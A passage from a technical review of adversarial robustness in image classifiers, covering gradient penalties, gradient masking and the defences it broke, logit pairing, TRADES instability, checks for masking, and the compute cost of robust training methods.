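The bracket contains what the ReLUs removed at layer ℓ, and the transposed weights map it back to the input. Passing the bracket forward through the remaining layers, without their ReLUs, gives a matching output direction φ_ℓ.

The rewriting is exact at the input but only approximate nearby, because v stays fixed while the input moves. In the example, adding (0, 0.2, −0.1) to z does not change the output of ReLU, since both units stay off. But this change is at right angles to v, so the fixed formula adds all of it to the output. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee that these are the directions an attacker would use.

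Johnson and Rim tested them on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits with 99.48% clean accuracy. They first rewrote its max-pooling layers using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). This gave the network seven ReLU layers, and therefore gave each image seven directions in a space of 784 pixel values. They set the perturbation budgets as fractions of the image's ℓ2 norm, which is about 9.2.

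The first attack moved each image along one direction at a time, by up to 30% of the image's norm. It fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. With steps of 10%, it succeeded on 0.64%, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% at that budget. These directions are therefore weak attacks, though stronger than random ones.

The researchers then took the perturbations that AutoAttack had found at 10% and removed the part lying in the seven-dimensional Householder subspace. This reduced the success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace reduced it only to 25.42%. This is good evidence that the perturbations have an unusually large component in the Householder subspace.

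The result is weaker evidence that the weakness is confined to that subspace. A random subspace of the same size contains about 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length on average, yet removing that part made 9% of the successful attacks fail. Many perturbations had probably pushed the input only just across the decision boundary, so shortening them in any direction might have stopped them working. A fairer control would shorten each perturbation by the same amount without changing its direction. Rerunning AutoAttack outside the subspace would also help, because an attacker who can't use one set of directions can look for others.

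For training, Johnson and Rim used the output directions and minimised

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_ℓ L(f(x) + γφ_ℓ, p(x))

Here f(x) is the vector of class scores, p(x) the model's own prediction, and γ a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is large when adding one of the output directions to the scores would change the prediction. The value of λ was adjusted at every update to keep the penalty at 1% of the ordinary loss.

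An epoch with the regulariser took 12.7 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as ordinary training (about 5.4 seconds) and as long as adversarial training with about 2.8 PGD steps. Adversarial training with 40 PGD steps took 110.5 seconds per epoch. A gradient penalty with double backpropagation is expected to take 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, so avoiding input derivatives did not clearly save time. The number of directions also grows with depth. But the implementation computed each direction separately, and sharing work between them could make it faster.

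The accuracies below are percentages under AutoAttack, with budgets relative to the image's ℓ2 norm.

| Budget | Ordinary | Householder | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
| 0.01 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| 0.02 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.05 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.10 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.15 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

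At a budget of 0.01, even the ordinary model scores 99.17%, so a defence can add almost no robustness. This weakens what Johnson and Rim regard as their main result, matching adversarial training at small budgets. The defended models' scores differ by at most 14 test images at budgets up to 0.02, and the Householder model had the highest validation accuracy of 25 training runs.

The results at larger budgets are more informative. At 0.10, the penalty added 17 points of robust accuracy, about three quarters of what PGD-40 training added. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1, the penalised model reached 70.05%, compared with 25.00% for the ordinary model and 88.67% for the PGD-40 model. Adversarial examples made on other models were less effective than direct attacks, which suggests that gradient masking does not explain the gain.

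The directions depend on the input but not on its label. The network amplifies changes along them, but they may not point towards the nearest decision boundary. All the experiments used handwritten digits, so it is unknown whether a few directions capture as much of an attack on larger images.

### Retraining without a cue

A sensitive direction in pixel space does not explain what rule the model has learned. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used gradient penalties to test such rules. They add to the loss, for each input,

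λ · Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k(x) )²

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A_d is 1 for input features that the model should ignore and 0 for the rest. With A_d set to 1 everywhere, this becomes a penalty on the whole gradient. A partial mask discourages some rules and leaves the model free to learn others.

The ordinary loss gradient vanishes when the model confidently gives the right answer, and the sum over all classes avoids this. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the score, so it stays large when p is close to 0 or 1 and vanishes at p = 0.5, where the model is undecided.

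Ross and colleagues added a misleading cue to the MNIST digits by putting a small grey square in a random corner of every image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary MNIST. When they penalised the input gradient inside the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

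This needs someone to mark the misleading features. When nobody knows what they are, Ross and colleagues search for alternative rules:

1. Train a model with no mask.
2. For each training input, mark every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new model's most important features to the mask and repeat.

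A domain expert can then compare the resulting models. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already had the ordinary test accuracy, even though nobody had marked the squares. By the last round, some models were using the squares again.

In an artificial dataset of five-by-five-pixel images, either of two rules is enough to separate the classes. In one class, all four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Models trained without a penalty always used the corners. When the corners were penalised, the next model used the top row. When the penalty covered both rules, the model had no alternative left and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

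Such a fall in accuracy may mean that no other rule exists, or that the penalty is too heavy for the model to learn anything. Ross and colleagues had to raise λ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 to produce the last model, and they warn that its accuracy may be misleading. They suggest choosing a λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary loss, and advise against tuning it on validation data that contains the same misleading cue.

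Successful retraining shows that the data support another rule. Showing that the original model relied on a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the predictions change. Randomising the shade of the squares did this. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues combined flower measurements with medical data, so that either set of features could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut accuracy from 92% to 81%. With a penalty on those measurements during training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them.

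### Explaining errors with a robust model

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used the features inside an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to describe the errors of an ordinary one. They chose a robust model because its features are easier to visualise. Changing an image to strongly activate one of these features tends to produce something a person can recognise, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary model mostly produces noise.

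The Barlow method runs all images of a class through the robust model and records the activations in its second-to-last layer. It then selects the 20 features that give the most information about which images the ordinary model gets wrong, and fits a small decision tree to separate errors from correct answers. For each feature in the tree, the developer sees the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images changed to activate it more.

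For images of purses, the most important feature responded to buckles. The ordinary model misclassified 30.85% of all purses but 41.79% of those with a low value for this feature, which accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses. Among images that the model labelled as Rhodesian Ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the error rate was 20.93% overall and 31.84% when a collar feature had a low value.

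In a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners, all could describe the features for at least one of the two groups of images they examined, and 10 could for both. Several recognised misleading cues, such as a feature for hair in a class of seat belts. These failures occur on natural images, so fixing them would not necessarily make the model more resistant to adversarial perturbations.

The features also come from a different model than the one being explained. With the simplest trees, Barlow found a substantial concentration of errors in 59.6% of classes for the ordinary model, compared with 97.7% for the robust model. Singla and colleagues say the analysis is correlational. Purses without a visible buckle may also be softer, further from the camera or partly covered. Editing only the buckle out of a photograph would directly test whether its absence causes errors.

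### Aligning gradients with edges

The gradients of robust models also differ from those of ordinary ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared each image's edges with its saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score for the correct class. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both the gradient-penalised model and the PGD-3 model. The ordinary model was most sensitive in flat regions and the robust models around edges.

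They trained a model to have this pattern, to find out whether it produces robustness or merely accompanies it. Their penalty increases the cosine similarity between a class score's gradient and a map of the image's edges, which restricts the gradient's direction but not its size. The model had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. An ordinary model has 0% under that attack, so the penalty had a large effect. The model's robust accuracy was over 60% of that from PGD-3 training.

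Two similar penalties failed. Training to align the loss gradient with the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Training to align the saliency map with the edges succeeded, but the model was not robust, so a saliency map that resembles the image is not enough for robustness. Saliency maps contain absolute values, so the gradient could match the edges in magnitude while its sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels.

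The successful penalty may work partly by making the scores for all likely classes respond to a perturbation in a similar way. The gaps between the scores would then change less, making the prediction harder to alter. For each image, the penalty draws one class at random, favouring the likely ones, but the target is the same edge map whichever class it draws. Training with a smooth target unrelated to edges could show how much the edges contribute. The edge-trained model had a higher saliency correlation (+0.61) than the two more robust models, so a stronger correlation does not mean more robustness.

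Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) had earlier asked a similar question in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained models to match saliency maps from an adversarially trained model, which made the models more robust than a Jacobian penalty did. But their penalty also encouraged small gradients, and the maps may have passed on other properties of the robust model. Smoother versions of the maps worked even better, which Noack and colleagues take as a sign that the method does more than copy the robust model. The edge experiment is a cleaner test because its targets come from the image alone.

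### From a high value to a defect

A claim that some measured quantity is the cause of a model's weakness depends on several premises:

1. The measurement holds for the inputs that the model will receive, and not just for its training data.
2. Models or inputs with higher values fail more often.
3. They still do so when other differences, such as confidence or clean accuracy, are held constant.
4. Changing the quantity, and as little else as possible, changes how often the model fails.

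The gradient norm meets this standard fairly well. It is much higher in fragile models, and penalising it gave Swin-B most of the robustness that adversarial training provides. But comparing images within a model mixes sensitivity with ordinary errors, so this comparison does not establish the third premise.

In *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025), the measurement does not carry over to new data. The regulariser penalises the angle between a layer's activations and the loss gradient at that layer. If the two are parallel, a small perturbation at right angles to the activations does not change the loss, to first order. With the penalty on the first layer, the average cosine of this angle was 0.94 on training images but only 0.47 on test images. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of the gradient at right angles to the activations is about a third as long as the whole gradient, and at 0.47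 it is 88% as long. The alignment therefore removes little of the sensitivity to such perturbations on new images. *DeepDefense* reports large gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, but these figures suggest that alignment at test time does not explain most of them.

A difference between robust and fragile models can also be irrelevant to robustness. The PGD-3 Swin-B had many gradient entries closer to zero than the gradient-penalised model did, almost all in the green channel. If smaller green gradients contributed to robustness, a heavier penalty on that channel should have increased it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the green-channel penalty, but AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly, from 51.66% to 51.38%.

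Even an experiment that changes the quantity directly can be hard to interpret. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied a few hidden activations that grow far larger than the rest during training, at about the same time as robustness tends to appear. To test for a causal link, they set the largest activations to zero and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack. In a small vision transformer, that share fell from 39.84% to 21.88%, while zeroing random activations left it at 38.75%.

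Zeroing the largest activations also reduced clean accuracy, from 71.88% to 59.38% in the transformer and from 63.48% to 25.98% in a small language model. The loss of robustness may therefore reflect general damage to the network. The random control does not rule this out, because most activations are small and zeroing a few of them changes very little. A better experiment would replace the massive activations with their average values instead of zero. Earlier work cited by Fahradyan and colleagues found that this barely affects ordinary performance, so any remaining loss of robustness would be easier to attribute to the activations themselves.

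## When a regulariser hides a weakness

A large input gradient is a fairly good sign that an image model is fragile, but a small one is weaker evidence that the model is robust. This is especially true after training with a gradient penalty, because the gradient can shrink while adversarial examples remain just as close to the original images.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses an earlier definition of gradient masking, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples. Some perturbation within the budget still makes a masked model err, but attacks that follow the gradient fail to find it. On a smooth model, the same attacks fail because no such perturbation exists. Smoothness lowers the highest loss anywhere within the budget, which is the loss that the robust objective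 minimises, while masking lowers only the loss that the attack reaches.

### A tiny gradient with no gain in robustness

Multiplying the logistic model's weights, (2, −1, 0.5), by ten shrank its loss gradient without making it more robust. Multiplying the original weights by 100 shrinks the gradient much further. The score rises from 0.45 to 45, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of about e⁻⁴⁵, or 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The norm of the loss gradient is this probability times the weights' ℓ1 norm, now 350, so it falls from 1.36 to about 10⁻¹⁷. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the answer is still 45/350 = 0.129.

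A penalty on the loss gradient does not prevent this. When the model classifies an input correctly, scaling up the weights eventually drives both the ordinary loss and the penalty towards zero. Only misclassified inputs limit this scaling, because both terms grow with the weights on those inputs, but a large network may misclassify few of its training images.

Dividing the rise in loss needed for an error by the gradient norm gives a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the scaled model, this estimate is 7 × 10¹⁶. Finlay and Oberman prove that dividing by the largest gradient norm anywhere gives a lower bound on the distance. The bound is 0.057 for the original model and 0.002 for the scaled one. Both are below the actual distance of 0.129, but the second is so small that it is almost useless.

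Making the model less confident doesn't help either. Dividing the original weights by 100 reduces the gradient norm to 0.017, but the rise in loss needed for an error also falls, from 0.200 to 0.002, and the distance is still 0.129. Finlay and Oberman's conditions for robustness therefore include a large rise in loss before the model errs, as well as a small gradient and an accurate first-order approximation.

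In exact arithmetic, FGSM would still fool the scaled model, since FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. But double precision keeps only about 16 digits, so the probability of the true label rounds to exactly 1. If the software then subtracts the label from that probability, the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same failure in trained networks. On voting datasets, two of the networks produced zero gradients during attacks, and the models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The paper traces the problem to floating-point arithmetic and overcomes it with a modified loss based on differences between class scores. In the logistic example, the gradient of the score is (200, −100, 50), which is large and points in the right direction.

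### The broken defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

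Some of these defences had no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), compared with 50% under the original attack.

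Other defences added randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable. One of them randomly resized and padded each image. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. PixelDefend passed each image through a generative model, which made the computation so deep that the gradients vanished. An attack that substituted a simpler function in the backward pass cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

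Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training appeared to give 80% robust accuracy. A new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The 80% figure was already doubtful, because adversarial examples made on a different model had lowered accuracy to 67% in the original evaluation, and an attacker with full access to the defended model should do at least as well.

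The seven defences changed the input, added randomness or tried to detect attacks, and none was a penalty on the training loss. The two defences that held up were adversarial training and a variant that also kept the scores for clean and perturbed images close together. The variant had only 15% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015. The study therefore gives little evidence against penalties. But it also mentions models whose gradients become misleading during training, and a penalty can encourage that.

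### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known example is *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. Logits are the class scores before their conversion to probabilities. The method minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(x), f(x + δ*) )

where f(x) contains the scores, D is a distance and δ* is the perturbation that an attack finds. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which compares probabilities instead of scores. On ImageNet at 16/255, the claimed accuracy under targeted attack was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

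In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the released evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy dropped sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the wrong class chosen in advance for 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%. The loss around the images was sometimes lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. The developers of logit pairing accepted the result but said their published figures came from other models that they had not released.

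Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also tested two penalties from the same paper that need less computation because they don't run an attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits at a budget of 76.5/255. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

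| Training | SPSA | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 94.4% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two penalties that need little compute lost nearly all their apparent robustness under stronger attacks. Adversarial logit pairing did not, and on digits it was as robust as adversarial training. But the released Tiny-ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% at 16/255 under a stronger attack. The same penalty can therefore make a model more robust on one dataset and mostly mask its weakness on another.

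### TRADES runs that overstate robustness

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, suspected that TRADES might share this problem. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and found very different results from runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
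| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who looked only at clean and PGD-10 accuracy would choose the unstable model, although it is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounts for most of the difference.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, all ten runs were unstable when β, the weight of the TRADES penalty, was 1. Seven of ten were unstable at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 results that TRADES achieves with the usual β of 6.

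The onset resembles catastrophic overfitting. In one run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, so the perturbations were making the images easier to classify. Training can reduce the TRADES penalty either by making the predictions stable or by making the loss surface so uneven that the attack gets stuck.

To detect a stuck attack, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

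ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here x′ is the attacked image and g is the loss gradient at x′. The value is zero if the attack has changed every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. Suppose g is (3, −1) and the budget is 0.1. A perturbation of (0.1, −0.1) gives 0, while (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.2, because the second pixel value has moved in the wrong direction.

When the FOSC rose above a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds that had been unstable, this raised mean AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation did not solve the problem. The FOSC adds little computation because validation already runs the attack, but it cannot detect masking that occurs when rounding makes the gradient zero, as in the scaled logistic model, because the FOSC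 is then zero too.

### Checks for masking

Rerunning an attack with more steps and random restarts shows whether the original search was long enough. If one random start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, 100 restarts find one about 10% of the time, while 10,000 almost always do. Mosbach and colleagues found images for which only a few starting points worked. They also recommend trying many combinations of step size and number of steps, since large steps can cross bumps in the loss surface that trap small ones.

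When a gradient-free attack beats gradient attacks, it is strong evidence that the regulariser is hiding a weakness, because an attacker with more information should not do worse. When it fails to beat them, that is weaker evidence that the model is robust. Logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, when the true figure was at most 5.0%. SPSA works without access to the gradient, but it estimates the slope from nearby outputs and follows it, so it can get stuck in the same places as PGD. Square Attack avoids that particular problem by searching at random.

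Accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows, and reach zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. If it doesn't, the attack is at fault. One of the voting models failed this test, because a larger budget did not always make the attack more successful. Even when a model passes, the attack may still miss adversarial examples at a small budget such as 4/255.

Attacks that compute their loss from a model's scores, rather than its probabilities, avoid the vanishing gradient caused by overconfidence. AutoAttack's alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. This loss does not remove bumps in the scores.

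The most demanding check is an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one designed after the defence is final. An attacker facing a model trained with a gradient penalty might start the search well away from the clean image, where training did not flatten the loss, or replace ReLU with a smooth function in the backward pass.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

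- single-step attacks beat multi-step ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a model that showed none of the signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because some defences mask gradients without showing these signs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems. It also describes a recent failure in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, where the software computed incorrect gradients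 through the cleaning step.

Adaptive attacks can also confirm that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested models that compress an image before classifying it. Under adaptive attacks, one model's robust accuracy collapsed, while two models that reconstructed more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. These defences are not regularisers, but the experiment shows that adaptive attacks can distinguish between defences that look alike under a standard attack.

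### How well the gradient penalties were checked

Finlay and Oberman used four attacks: PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the gradient-free Boundary attack, and LogBarrier, which does not rely on local gradients in the way PGD and Carlini–Wagner do. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other three did for a significant share, so reporting PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

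Finlay and Oberman also cite theoretical bounds as evidence against gradient masking, but they had to estimate the error of the first-order approximation by sampling. For the CIFAR-10 network with the stronger ℓ1 penalty, the resulting upper bound on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.30%, but attacks achieved an error rate of 58.69%. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images, so it supports their case but doesn't prove it.

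Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran more checks. They ran AutoAttack with extra steps and additional losses, transferred adversarial examples from another model, and confirmed that accuracy under PGD-100 fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. They also replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled to fit the ℓ∞ budget. This weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 54% to 65%, as one would expect on a model with useful gradients.

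To address adaptive attacks, they cite the variety of attacks in AutoAttack, but they do not design one against their penalty. AutoAttack covers the obvious weakness because some of its attacks do not use the cross-entropy gradient, which training made small. An attack designed around the penalty could still lower the 51.58% robust accuracy on ImageNet, though the other checks make a collapse unlikely.

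### Is masking a fault of regularisation?

Supporters of regularisation can argue that masking comes from particular penalties and weak evaluations, and much of the evidence supports them. Adversarial training with one or two attack steps causes masking without any penalty, and the broken defences of 2018 were not penalties either. Masking can't satisfy a Lipschitz constraint, because the constraint applies to every pair of inputs.

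Adversarial logit pairing kept some of its apparent benefit. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, its accuracy under the strongest attack that Mosbach and colleagues ran was 10.7%, compared with 6.7% for adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding the pairing penalty to training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%, but adding it to training on only adversarial images raised accuracy by just 0.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues caution that an uneven loss surface could explain some of the remaining benefit.

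A penalty can naturally lead to masking, because training lowers the penalised quantity in whatever way is easiest. If that quantity describes only the clean image, or depends on a short search for an attack, it can fall while the worst loss within the perturbation budget stays high. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing did not compute attacks during training, so nothing in their objectives measured the response to harmful perturbations.

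The gradient penalty on Swin-B could have failed in the same way, but label smoothing in the training recipe may have helped prevent it. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. With a target of 0.9, the scaled logistic model has a loss gradient of 0.1 × 350 = 35 instead of 10⁻¹⁷, so it can no longer keep the penalty small by being extremely confident. Label smoothing is not a general safeguard, because it can itself cause gradient masking, the subject of a 2021 paper by Lee, Bae and Yoon. Training the same transformer with the gradient penalty but without label smoothing would show how much label smoothing matters.

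## Robustness gained for the compute spent

A developer with a fixed amount of computing time can use it for a penalty, a stronger training attack, a larger network or more training images. Few published experiments compare these options directly, and small differences in the training set-up can affect robustness more than the choice of method.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To show that one method gives more robustness for its compute than another, a comparison has to hold several things equal:

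- the architecture, training data and starting weights;
- the norm and the budget, in training as well as in testing;
- the attack used for testing and the rule for choosing a checkpoint;
- the hardware and the numerical precision;
- the tuning effort, with every trial run added to the bill.

Results for Mehouachi and Jabari's fast training method, which adapts the norm of the FGSM step to the gradient, show how much these conditions matter. In their own setup, a wide network trained for 30 epochs, the method reached 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 41.65% for N-FGSM. When they trained a smaller ResNet-18 for 100 epochs under another group's protocol, it reached 46.77%, higher than on the wide network but below the 47.77% published for N-FGSM. Their ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence, because they took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper.

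The 100-epoch protocol comes from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which is also the source of the earlier AutoAttack comparison of GradAlign and ELLE. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than 20 methods in a single codebase. On CIFAR-10, every method trains the same ResNet-18 with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and without synthetic images. Each result is an average over three random seeds. They also record training time and peak memory, which most papers leave out.

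However, identical settings can be unfair to some methods. The benchmark uses plain stochastic gradient descent with a peak learning rate of 0.1. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a strong gradient penalty fails without an adaptive optimiser and a cautious start, so the penalty would probably do badly under this protocol for reasons a developer could easily fix. Giving every method the same tuning effort would be fairer, but it takes far more compute.

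On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao's claim that single-step methods can surpass PGD training holds only against the weaker of their two PGD baselines. They state that weight averaging was part of every method's training, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.33% without averaging and 50.49% with it. Fourteen single-step methods beat the first figure, and none beats the second.

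### Costs that a pass count misses

Computing second derivatives can take much longer than you would expect from the number of passes. Based on the number of passes, GradAlign should take about 2.25 times as long as FGSM training. In the benchmark it took 2.8 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images. On Tiny-ImageNet it also took 26% longer than PGD training with weight averaging and produced less robustness.

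Some of these methods also use more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign used 48% more than FGSM training, and ELLE used 94% more. Some methods without second derivatives use even more. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information saved about that image in earlier epochs, used 18.57 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for FGSM. Storing one 32-bit number for every pixel value of the 98,000 training images takes 4.8 GB. For ImageNet at the usual resolution, it would take about 770 GB, so a method like FGSM-PGI would have to store this information outside the graphics processor's memory.

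The search for a good λ can use up the time saved by a faster method. On Swin-B, training with the gradient penalty takes 63% as long as PGD-3 training for the same number of epochs, a saving of 37%. A second full-length run to try another λ would make the penalty slower than PGD-3 overall. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested other values in less time by training the finished model for 30 more epochs. Each of these trials takes 19% as long as a PGD-3 run, so two of them use up the saving. Adversarial training needs tuning as well, but for Swin-B a good recipe already existed. The search will matter less if the same λ turns out to work for other networks.

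Slower convergence adds to the total compute because training needs more updates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ordinary training ran for 50 epochs, while the gradient penalty and PGD-3 each ran for 300. The penalty takes 2.5 times as many passes per update as ordinary training, so with six times as many epochs it took 15 times as many passes over the whole run.

Some runs also fail. Mehouachi and Jabari trained one version of FGSM with three seeds, and one run collapsed at epoch 37. If a third of all runs failed, a developer would need 1.5 runs on average to get one good model, so a method that uses 1.4 times as much compute as FGSM training would in effect use 2.1 times as much. Three seeds are too few to estimate the failure rate well, and a developer who monitors robust accuracy can stop a failed run early.

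Testing can take more compute than training on a small dataset. An image that survives all of AutoAttack takes up to about 8,800 passes, counting two for each gradient step and one for each black-box query. If 5,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, testing them takes up to about 44 million passes, compared with about 20 million for the benchmark's 100 epochs of FGSM training. For Swin-B on ImageNet, the same kind of test would add only about 7% to the passes of a penalised training run. Developers usually choose λ with a weaker attack to save time, but this risks selecting a model that withstands that attack only because its gradients are misleading, as in some TRADES runs.

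### What an extra second buys on Swin-B

The Swin-B experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. The two robust models had the same architecture, data, starting weights and hardware, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested both with AutoAttack. From their timings and accuracies one can work out what each further step in training cost bought:

| Change in training | Extra seconds per batch | Points gained at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
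|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to gradient penalty | 1.099 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Gradient penalty to PGD-3 | 1.095 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 4.54 |

The two steps cost almost the same. At 4/255, the first gains 47 points of robust accuracy per extra second and the second gains 4.1. At 1/255, the second step gains less than half a point, which is about the size of the sampling error with 10,000 test images. (The paper's text puts the gain at 4/255 at 5.1 points, but its table gives 4.54, and so does the 8.8% relative increase that the text mentions alongside.)

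These figures overstate the penalty's advantage, because whichever method is counted first is credited with the points that are easiest to gain. PGD-3 on its own gains 56.12 points for 2.194 extra seconds, or about 26 points per second. FGSM training was also nearly as robust as the penalty until it collapsed, and it takes one pass fewer. The most useful missing comparison is with PGD-2, which takes 6 passes to the penalty's 5. If PGD-2 trained stably and was nearly as robust as PGD-3, the penalty's advantage would be small.

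The 30 extra epochs with a heavier penalty gained 0.90 points of robustness. Switching to PGD-3 instead would have gained about two and a half times as much per second of training, and it lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the heavier penalty. So once a developer has the robustness that the penalty gives easily, training with an attack is a better choice than making the penalty heavier.

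The robustness gained from the second step also depends on the network's activation function. On a ResNet-50 at 4/255, PGD-3 training gave 2.6 points more robustness than the penalty with GELU activations and 24.8 points more with ReLU. A developer who has to keep an existing ReLU network therefore gains much more from the compute spent on the attack than one who can use GELU.

### Single-step methods compared on cost

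Pan and Yao do not name the graphics processor they used, so Mehouachi and Jabari give training times as multiples of the time for FGSM training, which they reran on their own hardware to time their additions. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation limit of 8/255 for their methods and 13 of the 21 in the benchmark. A consistency penalty here discourages differences between the model's outputs at the start and end of the attack, or at other points near the image.

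| Training | Main change to FGSM | Clean | AutoAttack | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | Random start, smoother convergence | 80.54% | 48.64% | 0.91 |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 0.95 |
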